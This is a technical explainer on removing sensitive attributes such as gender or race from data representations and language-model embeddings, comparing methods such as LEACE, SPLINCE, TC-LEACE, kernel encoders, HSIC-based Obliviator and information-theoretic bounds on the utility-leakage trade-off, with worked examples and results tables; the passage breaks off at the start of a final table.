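| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared change | | 2 | 1 |

Both maps erase s completely, but LEACE changes the data half as much because it uses x₁ to rebuild the part of x₂ unrelated to s. If the features were uncorrelated and had equal variances, the two maps would be the same.

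The difference is large when a network keeps using the edited vectors. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer of several language models. LEACE raised the prediction loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. SAL, an orthogonal method that also doesn't correct for the mean, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 from predicting each token by its overall frequency. Erasing random directions instead left the loss at 0.69.

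LEACE's projection is oblique, so it can lengthen vectors, and in some layers they grew until the computation failed. Averaging the LEACE map with the orthogonal projection fixed this. The averaged map still erases s because both of the original maps do.

### Reconstruction as the utility

Fair principal component analysis (fair PCA) also tries to preserve x, but represents it with fewer numbers. Ordinary PCA keeps the directions of greatest variance, which minimises the error in reconstructing x. The constrained form of fair PCA also requires the new numbers to have zero covariance with s. Belrose and colleagues note that a 2023 version by Kleindessner and colleagues satisfies the erasure condition with suitable settings.

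The constrained problem has an exact solution. Every direction the encoder keeps must be perpendicular to k_s, so the designer restricts the covariance matrix of x to that subspace and takes its leading eigenvectors. A relaxed form tolerates some covariance and subtracts a penalty instead. For one direction g of length 1, it maximises

gᵀC_x g − μ(g·k_s)²,

where C_x is the covariance matrix of x. The solution is the leading eigenvector of C_x − μ k_s k_sᵀ. In the example with x₂ = x₁ + s, keeping one number gives:

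| Penalty μ | Direction kept | Variance of x kept | Variance of s leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary PCA) | (0.53, 0.85) | 87% | 28% |
| 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 83% | 20% |
| 4 | (0.96, 0.29) | 55% | 5% |
| Constrained form | (1, 0) | 33% | 0% |

The last row understates how much variance can be recovered. PCA reconstructs x along the same directions that it kept, so it rebuilds x₂ as zero. An unrestricted linear decoder would rebuild x₂ as x₁ and recover 67% of the variance. That decoder's output is exactly the LEACE vector. LEACE is therefore the constrained form with an unrestricted linear decoder and no limit on the number of directions.

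Neither method accounts for which parts of x a task needs. With a tight limit on size, fair PCA may drop a direction that has little variance but predicts y well.

### When the smallest edit is not the best one for the task

LEACE doesn't use y either, but for linear predictors and squared error this costs nothing. Suppose v·x is the least-squares predictor of y and the designer keeps using it after erasure. Its errors are uncorrelated with x, so

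E(y − v·z)² = E(y − v·x)² + E(v·x − v·z)².

The last term is the change that erasure makes to one weighted combination of features, and LEACE makes every such change as small as possible. The resulting error is γ_max, the same error that the eigenvector encoder reaches as λ approaches 1. No linear method that erases s can achieve a lower error.

The argument assumes that the predictor is the least-squares one for the same data. It can fail if the predictor was fitted with another loss, if it is nonlinear, or if the association between y and s changes after training. In the earlier example with s = x₁ and y = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, LEACE turns the prediction into 0.8x₂. This is the safest guess under squared error, but it varies less than the original, so a classifier with a fixed threshold would flag fewer people. A language model chooses words by comparing their scores, so shrinking some scores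 more than others can change its choice.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, therefore add a second equation. Their method, which later papers call SPLINCE, makes the smallest change to x that satisfies

P k_s = 0 and P k_y = k_y,

where k_y is the vector of covariances between x and y. A solution exists unless k_y points along k_s or, with several components, some combination of the target's covariances is also a combination of the sensitive attribute's. SPLINCE coincides with LEACE when the two sets of covariances are at right angles after whitening.

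In the example, SPLINCE replaces (x₁, x₂) with (0.75x₂, x₂), which has the same covariances with y as the original features. The old predictor now outputs 1.25x₂. Its squared error is 0.56, compared with 0.36 under LEACE, so preserving the covariances with y makes the prediction worse by this measure.

The factor of 1.25 is unavoidable. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that a linear map which keeps one direction exactly and deletes another must stretch some input by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. This bound is 1.25 at ρ = 0.6, 2.3 at 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. The more y and s overlap, the more SPLINCE must amplify the remaining task signal and any noise in it.

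### Whether protecting the target survives retraining

SPLINCE makes no difference if the designer retrains the final linear predictor without a penalty on its weights. Holstege and colleagues prove that all projections that delete the same directions then lead to identical predictions, because a reversible linear map converts the output of one into the output of any other. In the table of four records, a new predictor can recover x₁ equally well from (x₁, 0) and from (x₁, x₁). These projections remove only the information in the deleted directions, and for a yes-or-no attribute, LEACE, SPLINCE and Mean Projection all delete the same direction.

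With a penalty on large weights, the retrained predictors differ again. If the designer adds half the squared length of the weight vector to the squared error in the example, the retrained predictor is 0.53x₂ after LEACE and 0.61x₂ after SPLINCE. SPLINCE comes closer to the best predictor, 0.8x₂, because its task signal is larger and requires smaller weights.

Holstege and colleagues tested both this case and the case without retraining the predictor. In the first, they trained penalised classifiers to recognise professors' biographies after erasing gender, and toxic comments after erasing language. The erased attribute was linked to the label to varying degrees in the training data, but not in the test data. When the link was strong, SPLINCE was more accurate than LEACE and SAL, both overall and for the group with the lowest accuracy.

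In the second, they edited the last layer of Llama language models without retraining. The aim was to stop stereotypes about professions from affecting whether the models predicted "he" or "she", while keeping the effect of factual gender, as in "waitress". For Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in the stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6. All three methods reduced that factor to between 0.8 and 0.9. The factor for factual gender was 15.7 originally, 5.9 after SAL, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLINCE.

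SPLINCE therefore strengthened the model's use of factual gender by half instead of preserving it, as the stretching would suggest. The same happened in Llama 2 13B, but in Llama 3 8B the factor fell from 19.0 to 13.4 with SPLINCE and to 7.7 with LEACE. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when SPLINCE should beat LEACE, and that SPLINCE sometimes fails in a network's middle layers.

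Retraining can also undo some of the effect of erasure. In the biographies, Belrose and colleagues measured the gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identified their profession. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 0.158.

### Putting shared directions back

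Another way to protect the target is to erase the attribute only partially. *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* (Shi, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) uses sufficient dimension reduction, which looks for a few directions in x that contain all the information x carries about a variable. An earlier method, sufficient projection, finds these directions for s and removes them all. Shi and colleagues also find the directions for y, and separate those that s and y share.

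Sequential fair projection starts with the target's directions that are at right angles to the sensitive ones. It then adds the shared directions back one at a time and trains a predictor at each step. Among the predictors that keep enough of the original accuracy, such as at least 95%, the designer picks the one with the smallest gap between groups. The number of shared directions added back replaces λ and has only a few possible values.

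Shi and colleagues state that predictions are independent of s before any shared direction is restored. This can fail when features are correlated, for the same reason that INLP can fail. In the example with x₂ = x₁ + s, the sensitive direction is x₂ − x₁, but the perpendicular direction, x₁ + x₂, still contains s. Whitening the features first would remove the correlation.

They tested the method on the Adult data and on a Portuguese bank's marketing records. In the bank data, the target is whether a client takes out a deposit, and the sensitive attribute is whether the client is over or under 25. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the groups' shares of positive predictions.

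| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult gap | Bank accuracy | Bank gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no erasure | 84.9% | 17.4 | 91.2% | 6.7 |
| INLP | 68.3% | 4.2 | 70.1% | 0.9 |
| R-LACE | 72.8% | 5.2 | 72.5% | 1.0 |
| Sufficient projection | 70.5% | 4.3 | 70.8% | 1.0 |
| Sequential fair projection | 76.9% | 3.8 | 89.7% | 0.5 |

Sequential fair projection has the best accuracy and the smallest gap of the four erasure methods on both datasets. But about 76% of the people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less, and about 88% of the bank's clients declined the deposit, so always guessing the more common answer would almost match the method's accuracy, with no gap. The other three methods are less accurate than that guess, which suggests a problem with how the predictors were fitted rather than a loss caused by erasure. On the Adult data, the linear encoder of Sadeghi and colleagues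 hid gender while losing only about one percentage point of accuracy.

### Erasing within each task group

Erasing s from the population as a whole can leave it visible among people with the same y. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that when y and s are associated yes-or-no attributes, this must happen if z keeps any linear information about y. The covariance of z with s splits into two parts:

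Cov(z, s) = (average covariance within the two y groups) + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(m₁ − m₀).

Here q is the share of records with y = 1, ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares with s = 1 in the two y groups, and m₁ and m₀ are the groups' average z. If y and s are associated and m₁ and m₀ still differ, the second part isn't zero. Full erasure makes the total zero, so the first part must cancel the second. A linear attacker who knows y can then do better than a constant guess in at least one group. SPLINCE cannot avoid this, since it keeps m₁ − m₀ unchanged by design.

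The INLP paper had already suggested training each classifier on members of a single profession, to bring the erasure closer to holding within each profession. He et al. give a closed-form version of this idea, TC-LEACE, which applies the LEACE formula to the covariances within the two y groups. It removes at most two directions, and z can still contain whatever information y contains about s.

One test compared LEACE with TC-LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for the collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731,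 while TC-LEACE lowered it only to 0.865. Among images with the same diagnosis, a linear attacker predicting the chest tube reached 0.606 after LEACE and 0.624 after TC-LEACE, down from 0.822 on the original vectors.

On this task, most of the utility LEACE lost came from blocking inferences that anyone who knows the diagnosis can make anyway. Whether blocking them is worthwhile depends on what the designer wants to hide. If nobody should be able to infer the tube at all, TC-LEACE is the wrong choice, because an attacker without the diagnosis did better against it than against LEACE (0.857 compared with 0.804).

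These X-rays also test the theorem about retraining. With retrained linear models, SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 in AUROC.

TC-LEACE helps mainly when the two attributes are strongly associated. In a test on 85 pairs of attributes in the CelebA photographs, the third of pairs with the strongest association saw a reduction of about two thirds in the part of the loss that He and colleagues attribute to the association. TC-LEACE made almost no difference for the other pairs, and the overall improvement wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

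Erasure within groups can also be done during training. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) fits a separate LEACE map for each value of y and refits the maps after every five passes through the training data. With a fixed map, an encoder that is still learning can move the private information into directions that the map doesn't delete.

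## Leakage that linear attackers miss

Suppose the representation z is a single number with a standard normal distribution, and the sensitive attribute is s = z². The covariance of z and s is the average of z³, which is zero because positive and negative values cancel. The best linear attacker therefore always predicts the average of s. LEACE would leave z unchanged, even though an attacker could recover s exactly by squaring z.

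### Three conditions for hiding an attribute

A designer might ask for any of three conditions, each implied by the next. The weakest is zero covariance. The second is mean independence, where the average of s is the same at every value of z, or E[s | z] = E[s]. The example fails this condition because s is 4 at z = 2 and 0 at z = 0. The strongest is full independence, where the whole distribution of s is the same at every value of z.

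To see the difference between the last two, let z be standard normal again, and let a fair coin decide whether s = z or s = −z. At z = 2, s is equally likely to be 2 or −2, so its average is zero, and the same is true at every other value of z. No attacker of any form can therefore beat a constant guess in squared error. But if s is the amount a person gained or lost on an investment, the attacker can still learn the size of the gain or loss from z, though not which of the two it was.

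In *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, Sadeghi and colleagues prove that an encoder trained against the best squared-error attacker secures mean independence and nothing more, even if the attacker can use any function of z. The best guess is E[s | z], and its error is

Var(s) − Var(E[s | z]).

This error reaches its maximum, Var(s), exactly when E[s | z] is constant.

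For a yes-or-no attribute, the average of s is the probability of a yes, so mean independence and full independence are the same. This also holds for categories coded as zero-or-one columns. A squared-error attacker can therefore miss leakage about an attribute such as gender only if its functions are too simple. With an attribute such as age, it can also miss leakage that doesn't change the average of s, because squared error only detects changes in the average.

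### A kernel for the encoder

Sadeghi and colleagues extended their exact linear solution to nonlinear encoders by transforming the inputs first. A function φ turns each record x into a longer list of features, such as squares and products of the original features, and the encoder is linear in φ(x). The list can be infinitely long, because the computation needs only the kernel k(x, x′), a function that returns the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′) without computing either list. Each number in z is a weighted sum of the kernel values between x and the n training records, plus a constant.

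The solution has the same form as before. The designer computes the kernel value for every pair of training records, centres the resulting matrix, and finds an orthonormal basis L for its columns. The matrix B becomes

B = Lᵀ(λ SᵀS − (1 − λ) YᵀY)L,

where S and Y hold the centred attribute values with one column per record. The encoder again keeps the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. The computation takes on the order of n³ operations, so with many records the designer has to approximate the kernel matrix from a sample of them.

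The kernel gives the encoder more ways to separate y from s, but it does not protect against a wider class of attackers, because the predictor and the assumed attacker are still linear in z. Suppose x is standard normal, φ(x) consists of x and x², the target is y = x and the sensitive attribute is s = x². The two features are uncorrelated, so the exact solution keeps x and drops x² for every λ below 1. This solution has full utility and no linear leakage, but a nonlinear attacker can recover s by squaring z, as in the opening example.

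The extra flexibility helped in some experiments. On the artificial data with two shapes and two colours, the kernel encoder reduced the attacker's accuracy on colour to 50% while keeping more accuracy on shape than the linear encoder did. On the Yale faces, it identified the person in 86% of test images, compared with 81% for the linear encoder, and the attacker's accuracy on light direction was 20%, the level expected from guessing. On the Adult data, the two encoders had identical results.

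The hardest test was CIFAR-100, where the encoder had to keep an image's broad group (one of 20) and hide its exact class (one of 100). Each group contains five equally common classes, so an attacker who knows the group can guess the class correctly one time in five, compared with one in a hundred without it. No encoder can keep the group perfectly and reduce the attacker's accuracy below one in five.

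Sadeghi and colleagues applied a polynomial kernel of degree five to the 64 features from the pre-trained network, a ResNet. After fixing each encoder, they trained a new predictor and a new attacker, both two-layer networks with 64 neurons per layer, so the attackers were stronger than the linear ones in the theory. Even at large λ, the kernel encoder still kept accuracy on the groups high and attacker accuracy low, and it clearly outperformed the linear encoder. Its trade-off was comparable to those of two neural methods, including MaxEnt-ARL, and it predicted the target more accurately than both, even though those methods could adapt the whole image network and had trained against attackers as strong as the ones in the test.

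A linear predictor needs 19 dimensions to separate the 20 groups, and a linear attacker would need 99 to separate all 100 classes. At large λ, where z has shrunk from 19 dimensions to one, the attacker can separate very few classes, but the predictor also becomes less accurate.

### A kernel for the attacker

A designer can also apply the kernel to z, which widens the class of attackers. *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* does this with a kernel ridge regression attacker, which predicts s from a linear combination of the features φ(z) and penalizes large weights. The deep encoder is trained using the gradient of the exact formula for this attacker's error, so the method doesn't need a separately trained attacker, which could lag behind the encoder's updates. The method converged three to five times faster than existing adversarial training.

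If its features included squares, this attacker would find s = z², and the encoder would have to change z. The protection would still be limited, because the penalty rules out complicated functions that another attacker might use, and training against squared error can achieve mean independence at best.

### Which functions a measure compares

Covariance can detect any form of dependence if the designer first applies the right functions to both variables. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, HSIC, tries them all at once:

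HSIC(z, s) = Σ_a Σ_b Cov(a(z), b(s))².

The sums run over a basis of functions a(z) and a basis of functions b(s), each given by its own kernel. With suitable kernels, such as Gaussians, HSIC is zero only if z and s are independent.

HSIC is hard to optimise exactly, because z is itself a function of x and a(z) puts one kernel inside another. In their work on the kernel trade-off, Sadeghi and colleagues avoid this by transforming only s:

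Dep(z, s) = Σ_j Σ_b Cov(z_j, b(s))²,

where z_j is the j-th number in z. They measure utility in the same way, by Dep(z, y), and maximise

(1 − λ) Dep(z, y) − λ Dep(z, s).

Since multiplying z by ten would multiply both terms by a hundred, they also require the numbers in z to have variance 1 and no correlation with each other, up to a small correction γ for numerical stability. The optimum then comes from a generalised eigenvalue problem,

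A f = τ (C + γI) f,

where C is the covariance of the transformed inputs and A = (1 − λ)A_y − λA_s combines their squared covariances with functions of y and of s. An ordinary eigenvalue problem has the identity matrix in place of C + γI, and whitening the inputs turns one into the other. The encoder keeps the solutions f whose eigenvalue τ isn't negative. The sign is the reverse of that for B because this is a maximisation.

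The method therefore gives a global optimum for a measure that seems to cover nonlinear leakage. The next table compares four measures on three examples. In the second example, u is normal with mean zero and z reveals the size of s but not its sign.

| Measure of leakage | Functions of z | Functions of s | s = z² | z = cos u, s = sin u | s = z or −z by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attacker | z itself | s itself | zero | zero | zero |
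| Squared-error attacker of any form | any | s itself | positive | zero | zero |
| Dep | z itself | any | zero | positive | zero |
| HSIC | any | any | positive | positive | positive |

Dep is zero for s = z² because z is equally likely to be positive or negative at every value of s. Sadeghi and colleagues nevertheless argue that Dep captures all forms of dependence in practice, because they assume that z and b(s) are close to jointly normal. If their joint distribution is normal, zero covariance implies independence. Each number in z is a weighted sum of many kernel values, and classical results show that low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are often close to normal. They note that if the assumption fails, a Dep of zero guarantees only that z is mean independent of s.

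The assumption is strong. In the opening example, z is normal, but z and s are not jointly normal. The encoder selects its projections for their relation to y, and a z that separates two target classes well tends to have two peaks, unlike a normal distribution. If s is a category, b(s) takes only a few values and cannot be normal. Every function of a category is a weighted sum of its zero-or-one columns, so for gender a Dep of zero means only that each group has the same average z, which is the condition for linear erasure.

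### Results on artificial data, census records and faces

Sadeghi and colleagues designed an artificial dataset on which squared-error attackers must fail. Each of its 18,000 records is generated from four independent standard normal numbers, u₁ to u₄. The encoder's input is cos(πuᵢ/6) for all four, with a little noise. The sensitive attribute consists of sin(πu₁/6), sin(πu₂/6), cos(πu₃/6) and cos(πu₄/6). The target has 16 classes, one for each combination of the four uᵢ being close to zero or far from it.

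The cosine of an angle determines the size of its sine but not the sign, so the attacker's best guess for each of the two sines is always zero. Squared error therefore doesn't push the encoder to drop the first two inputs. An encoder that keeps only those inputs still preserves whether u₁ and u₂ are far from zero, which is enough to predict the right class about one time in four, compared with one in sixteen by guessing. But z also reveals the sizes of two sensitive values almost exactly.

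In the experiment, the 2019 kernel method and neural encoders trained against squared-error attackers covered only a small part of the frontier. No λ brought their leakage to zero, as measured by kernel canonical correlation, the highest correlation between any smooth function of z and any smooth function of s. The encoders based on Dep came close to zero leakage, but only when the size of z could shrink as λ rose. When the size stayed at 15, the value used for λ = 0, the trade-off was worse and z leaked some information about s at every λ.

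The experiment also included a neural encoder trained with the full HSIC, which should detect every kind of dependence. It achieved a worse trade-off than the simpler measure did, which Sadeghi and colleagues attribute to gradient descent not being guaranteed to find the global optimum. A better measure of leakage may therefore help little if the encoder cannot be optimised for it.

The Folktables census records cover 76,225 people in Washington and 196,967 in New York, with employment as the target and age as the sensitive attribute. Unfairness here is how much the predicted employment rate varies with age. Apart from the missing part of the New York frontier, the Dep encoders considerably outperformed the other methods. Neural adversarial training gave very different results between random seeds. Deleting age from the Washington inputs barely changed the trade-off for any method and slightly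 reduced utility, so the other columns must contain much of the information about age.

On the CelebA photographs, the target was whether a person has high cheekbones, and the sensitive attribute combined gender and age into four categories. The inputs were 256 features from a pre-trained network. The 2019 method did as well as the new one, as expected when the target and the sensitive attribute are both categorical.

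To support the near-normality assumption, Sadeghi and colleagues plot Dep against the other measures of leakage. On every dataset, Dep rises with the other measures and approaches zero as they do. This is reassuring about these encoders, but on the census records and photographs they compare Dep with the unfairness of a single predictor. A different attacker could still find sensitive information in z that this predictor doesn't use.

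### Measuring leakage in bits

Mutual information doesn't require a choice of functions. I(s; z) is the reduction in uncertainty about s from knowing z, and it is zero only if the two are independent. It is also the largest improvement in average log loss that any attacker, however complex, can achieve over always predicting the overall frequencies of s.

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020), in *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*, use it to state two constrained problems. For privacy, where the later use of z is unknown, they

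minimise I(s; z), subject to I(x; z | s) ≥ r.

The second quantity, what z tells about x beyond s, is the utility that Song and colleagues maximised under a limit on leakage. For fairness, where the target y is known, the problem becomes

minimise I(s; z) + I(x; z | s, y), subject to I(y; z | s) ≥ r.

The extra term penalises information that has nothing to do with either attribute.

The Lagrangian for privacy is I(s; z) − ν I(x; z | s), where ν is the weight on utility. The encoder sees only x, so everything z reveals about s comes through x, and the information splits as

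I(x; z) = I(s; z) + I(x; z | s).

Substituting for I(s; z) gives the equivalent objective

I(x; z) − (1 + ν) I(x; z | s).

The same steps turn the fairness problem into I(x; z) − (1 + ν) I(y; z | s). This expression has no leakage term, so training needs no attacker. It penalizes all the information z carries about x and rewards only information about y that s doesn't already provide. In practice, the network that reconstructs x or predicts y receives s as an extra input, so storing s in z brings no benefit.

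None of these terms can be computed exactly for a neural encoder. I(x; z) depends on the distribution of z over the whole population, and the other terms depend on the exact probabilities of x or y given z and s. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues replace these distributions with simpler ones, which gives an upper bound on the information that z carries about x and a lower bound on the useful part. Combining the two gives an upper bound on the objective, and gradient descent can reduce this bound. A low bound means that the weighted sum is low, but it doesn't determine how much of the sum is leakage.

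They therefore estimated the leakage separately with another neural network. On the Adult data, the estimated leakage was 0.01 to 0.08 for their method and 0.28 to 0.63 for two older variational methods whose encoders receive s as an input. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted gender from z with 60% to 64% accuracy for their method and 79% to 95% for the older methods.

Always guessing "male", without using z, would be right for 67% of the records. This attacker did worse, probably because it had fitted chance patterns in its training data. The large gap to the older methods is still convincing, but the low accuracy doesn't show that z contains no information about gender. The estimated leakage of up to 0.08 suggests that it contains a little.

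### Nonlinear erasure and its cost

Early attempts to extend erasure to nonlinear attackers transform x with a kernel and then remove the linear trace of s from the transformed features. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this stops only attackers that are linear in those features. An attacker can apply a second nonlinear function to the result, as it can square z in the opening example.

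Their method, Obliviator, reduces the full HSIC between z and s and gives up the exact solution. It alternates between two steps:

1. A small neural encoder learns to lower the HSIC between z and s while keeping z dependent on the original vectors, on the encoder's current input and, if labels are available, on the target.
2. An eigenvalue problem picks functions of z that have zero covariance with functions of s and high covariance with the information to be kept. Their values become the input for the next encoder.

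Each round removes a little more of s. In comparisons without repeated rounds, a single encoder never fully erased s, and its results began to oscillate.

The experiments again used biographies labelled by profession and gender, and two sets of tweets labelled by race. Akbari and colleagues attacked each representation with neural networks and support vector machines and reported the most successful attack. On vectors from a BERT model fine-tuned for the task, the best earlier method on each dataset left the attacker 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common group. On the original BERT vectors, the gap was 8 to 12 points. Obliviator brought the attackers close to chance in every case.

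The loss of utility depended heavily on how strongly the two attributes were associated. One experiment varied this association by changing the mix of tweets, as in the earlier test of INLP. In the 80% version, 80% of the happy tweets but only 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. The erasure used no sentiment labels. The table shows sentiment accuracy as erasure reduced the attacker's accuracy on race.

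| Version | Before erasure | Attacker at 75% | Attacker at 65% | Attacker at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 75.4% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 74.7% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 70.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

On balanced data, protecting against nonlinear attackers lowered task performance by less than one percentage point, about as much as INLP's protection against linear attackers alone. In the 80% version, it lowered performance by almost 15 points. Akbari and colleagues attribute this larger drop to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of the dependence in the wider population. A simpler explanation is that sentiment and race are associated in such a sample, so removing information about race must also remove some information about sentiment.

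The loss in accuracy also depends on which model produced the vectors. On the biographies, erasure reduced accuracy on profession by similar amounts for BERT and GPT-2 vectors, but only slightly for vectors from a larger DeepSeek model when the method could use the profession labels. The biographies and both attributes were the same, so at least part of the loss with BERT came from how that model mixes information about the two attributes.

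The last traces of an attribute take the longest to remove. On the original BERT vectors of the biographies, without profession labels, the method took 22 seconds to lower the attacker's accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 70%. The whole run took 483 seconds, including 324 to lower accuracy from 60% to chance.

### Attackers outside the guarantee

A guarantee covers only the class of attackers it has been proved for. LEACE protects against linear attackers, and training against kernel ridge regression protects at best against functions that the kernel and its penalty allow. An HSIC of exactly zero would protect against every attacker, but there is no proof that Obliviator reaches it. Akbari and colleagues describe finding an exact solution with a guarantee for nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

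Without such a proof, the designer has to rely on tests, and a weak attacker can make a poor encoder look good. In one trial by Akbari and colleagues, neural attackers did no better than chance at predicting gender from the output of a deeper encoder used without the second step, while a support vector machine reached about 80% accuracy. When the same representation was compressed to fewer dimensions, the neural attackers also reached about 80%. The information had been in the original representation, but the first networks had failed to learn how to use it. The main experiments therefore used three neural networks and seven support vector machines to attack each representation. Random forests and a deeper network, added as a further check, were less successful than these.

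A representation can leak sensitive information even when its estimated HSIC is very low, because estimating HSIC from a finite sample requires smooth functions. Suppose an encoder rounds z to three decimals and writes a person's gender in the fourth, as 0 or 1. A smooth function hardly changes over a distance of 0.0001, so the estimated dependence is almost zero, but an attacker who reads the fourth decimal recovers the gender every time.

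## How much utility the data force one to give up

If an encoder hides gender but predicts income poorly, a better encoder may exist, or the data may not allow one. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) studies this question for fair classifiers. It uses "aleatoric" for the part of the problem that no method can remove and "epistemic" for the part that a better method could. Separating the two requires knowing the best trade-off any encoder could reach.

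Zhao and colleagues derive this limit on what they call the information plane, whose axes are utility and leakage. When y and s are categorical, they measure utility as the mutual information I(y; z) and leakage as I(s; z), both in bits. They first assume that x determines both y and s. An encoder that passes x on unchanged then has utility H(y), the entropy of y, and leakage H(s). Every other encoder lies in the rectangle with sides H(y) and H(s).

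### The price of hiding a yes-or-no attribute

Suppose y and s are both yes-or-no attributes, and let Δ be the difference between the two groups' shares of y = 1. Zhao and colleagues prove that the highest utility at zero leakage is

H(y) − Δ H(s).

In the paper's version of the Adult data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn more than $50,000, so Δ is 0.197. The entropy of income, H(y), is about 0.80 bits and that of gender, H(s), is about 0.91, so completely hiding gender removes 0.18 bits of information about income and leaves about 0.62.

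The encoder that reaches this limit gives each person a random number between 0 and 1, drawn evenly from a range that depends on gender and income:

| | Earns more than $50,000 | Earns $50,000 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0 to 0.113 | 0.113 to 1 |
| Men | 0 to 0.310 | 0.310 to 1 |

The 11.3% of women with high incomes are spread evenly over the part of the interval below 0.113, and the other women over the rest. Men are placed the same way, with the boundary at 0.310. The numbers are therefore spread evenly over the whole interval in both groups, so a person's number can't be used to infer their gender. Everyone below 0.113 has a high income and nobody above 0.310 does. Between these values, the men have high incomes and the women don't, so anyone who sees such a number is exactly as unsure about income as about gender. A share Δ of people have numbers in this range, which gives the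 loss of Δ H(s).

The loss is largest when the groups are equal in size, because H(s), the entropy of the sensitive attribute, is then highest. Zhao and colleagues explain that when one group is very small, an encoder can achieve independence by making more errors on that group, which adds little to the average error.

At the other end of the frontier, an encoder that keeps all the utility must leak at least I(s; y), the information that the target carries about the sensitive attribute. An encoder that outputs only y achieves this minimum. For Adult, the minimum is 0.037 bits, and eliminating that leakage means giving up 0.18 bits of utility. Choosing at random between this encoder and the zero-leakage one reaches every point on the straight line between them. For classification, Zhao and colleagues don't determine whether other encoders can do better than this line.

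### Bounds for limited leakage

Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, limit the leakage to ε bits and allow any number of categories. Their bound is

I(y; z) ≤ H(y | s) + ε,

where H(y | s) is the uncertainty about y that remains once s is known. It holds because z cannot carry more information about y than about y and s together. That total is the information about s, at most ε, plus the information about y once s is known, at most H(y | s).

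On the Adult figures, H(y | s) is about 0.77 bits. If the designer allows 0.02 bits of leakage, the upper bound on utility is 0.79 bits, and mixing the two corner encoders reaches 0.72. The two values are equal at a leakage of 0.037 bits. At zero leakage the bound of 0.77 is loose, but Zamani and colleagues give a tighter one there, which reduces to H(y) − Δ H(s) for two binary attributes.

They construct encoders that come within H(s | y) bits of the bound, provided z is allowed to carry enough information about x. If y determines s, H(s | y) is zero and the encoder is optimal. In one of their examples, the target is a handwritten digit and the sensitive attribute is which of three groups the digit belongs to. For the Adult dataset, the guarantee is uninformative because H(s | y) is 0.87 bits, which is larger than the bound itself.

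In this analysis the encoder may use y and s directly. An encoder that uses only x can lose much more utility. Suppose x is a single yes-or-no answer, and s is 1 for 40% of people who answer no and 50% of those who answer yes. Any z that changes the odds of a yes also changes the odds that s is 1. Hiding s completely therefore requires hiding x completely, which reduces utility to zero. Zamani and colleagues show that this happens whenever the matrix of probabilities of s given x is invertible. Yet if both answers are equally common, x contains only 0.007 bits of information about s, so a designer who tolerates that much leakage can pass x on unchanged.

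The task may also be unknown. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) measures utility as the information z carries about x as a whole, and assumes that x has finitely many values and determines s. At zero leakage, z can carry at most H(x | s) bits. For example, if x is one of 1,024 equally common words, half masculine and half feminine, an encoder can pair each masculine word with a feminine one and output only the pair's number. This keeps 9 of the 10 bits and hides the gender. If the groups have different distributions, the best matching is hard to compute exactly, but a fast approximation comes within 0.53 bits of it.

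When z keeps nine of the ten bits in x, how much meaning it preserves depends on which words are paired. Pairing "king" with "queen" preserves more of the meaning than pairing "king" with "waitress", although both keep the same number of bits. A high value of I(x; z) therefore doesn't guarantee that z is useful for a particular task.

### The frontier under squared error

For numerical attributes Zhao and colleagues measure explained variance and find the whole frontier instead of only its ends. Let ρ be the size of the correlation between y and s, and let q be the share of the variance of s that z leaks. For q up to ρ², the share of the variance of y that z can keep is at most

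(ρ√q + √((1 − ρ²)(1 − q)))².

Above ρ², leakage no longer limits utility. Here the predictor and the attacker may use any function of z, and the encoder may be nonlinear and random.

Geometrically, the vectors c_y and c_s form an angle whose cosine is ρ. At leakage q, the encoder's direction makes an angle with c_s whose cosine is √q. The best direction lies in the plane of the two vectors, on the far side of c_y from c_s, so its angle to c_y is the difference between these two angles. The expression in brackets in the formula is the cosine of that difference, and its square is the share of utility kept.

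In the earlier linear example, ρ is 0.6, and the encoder for λ = 0.5 leaks 10% of the variance of s. The formula gives (0.190 + 0.759)² = 0.90, the same 90% as before. Other correlations give:

| Leakage allowed | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
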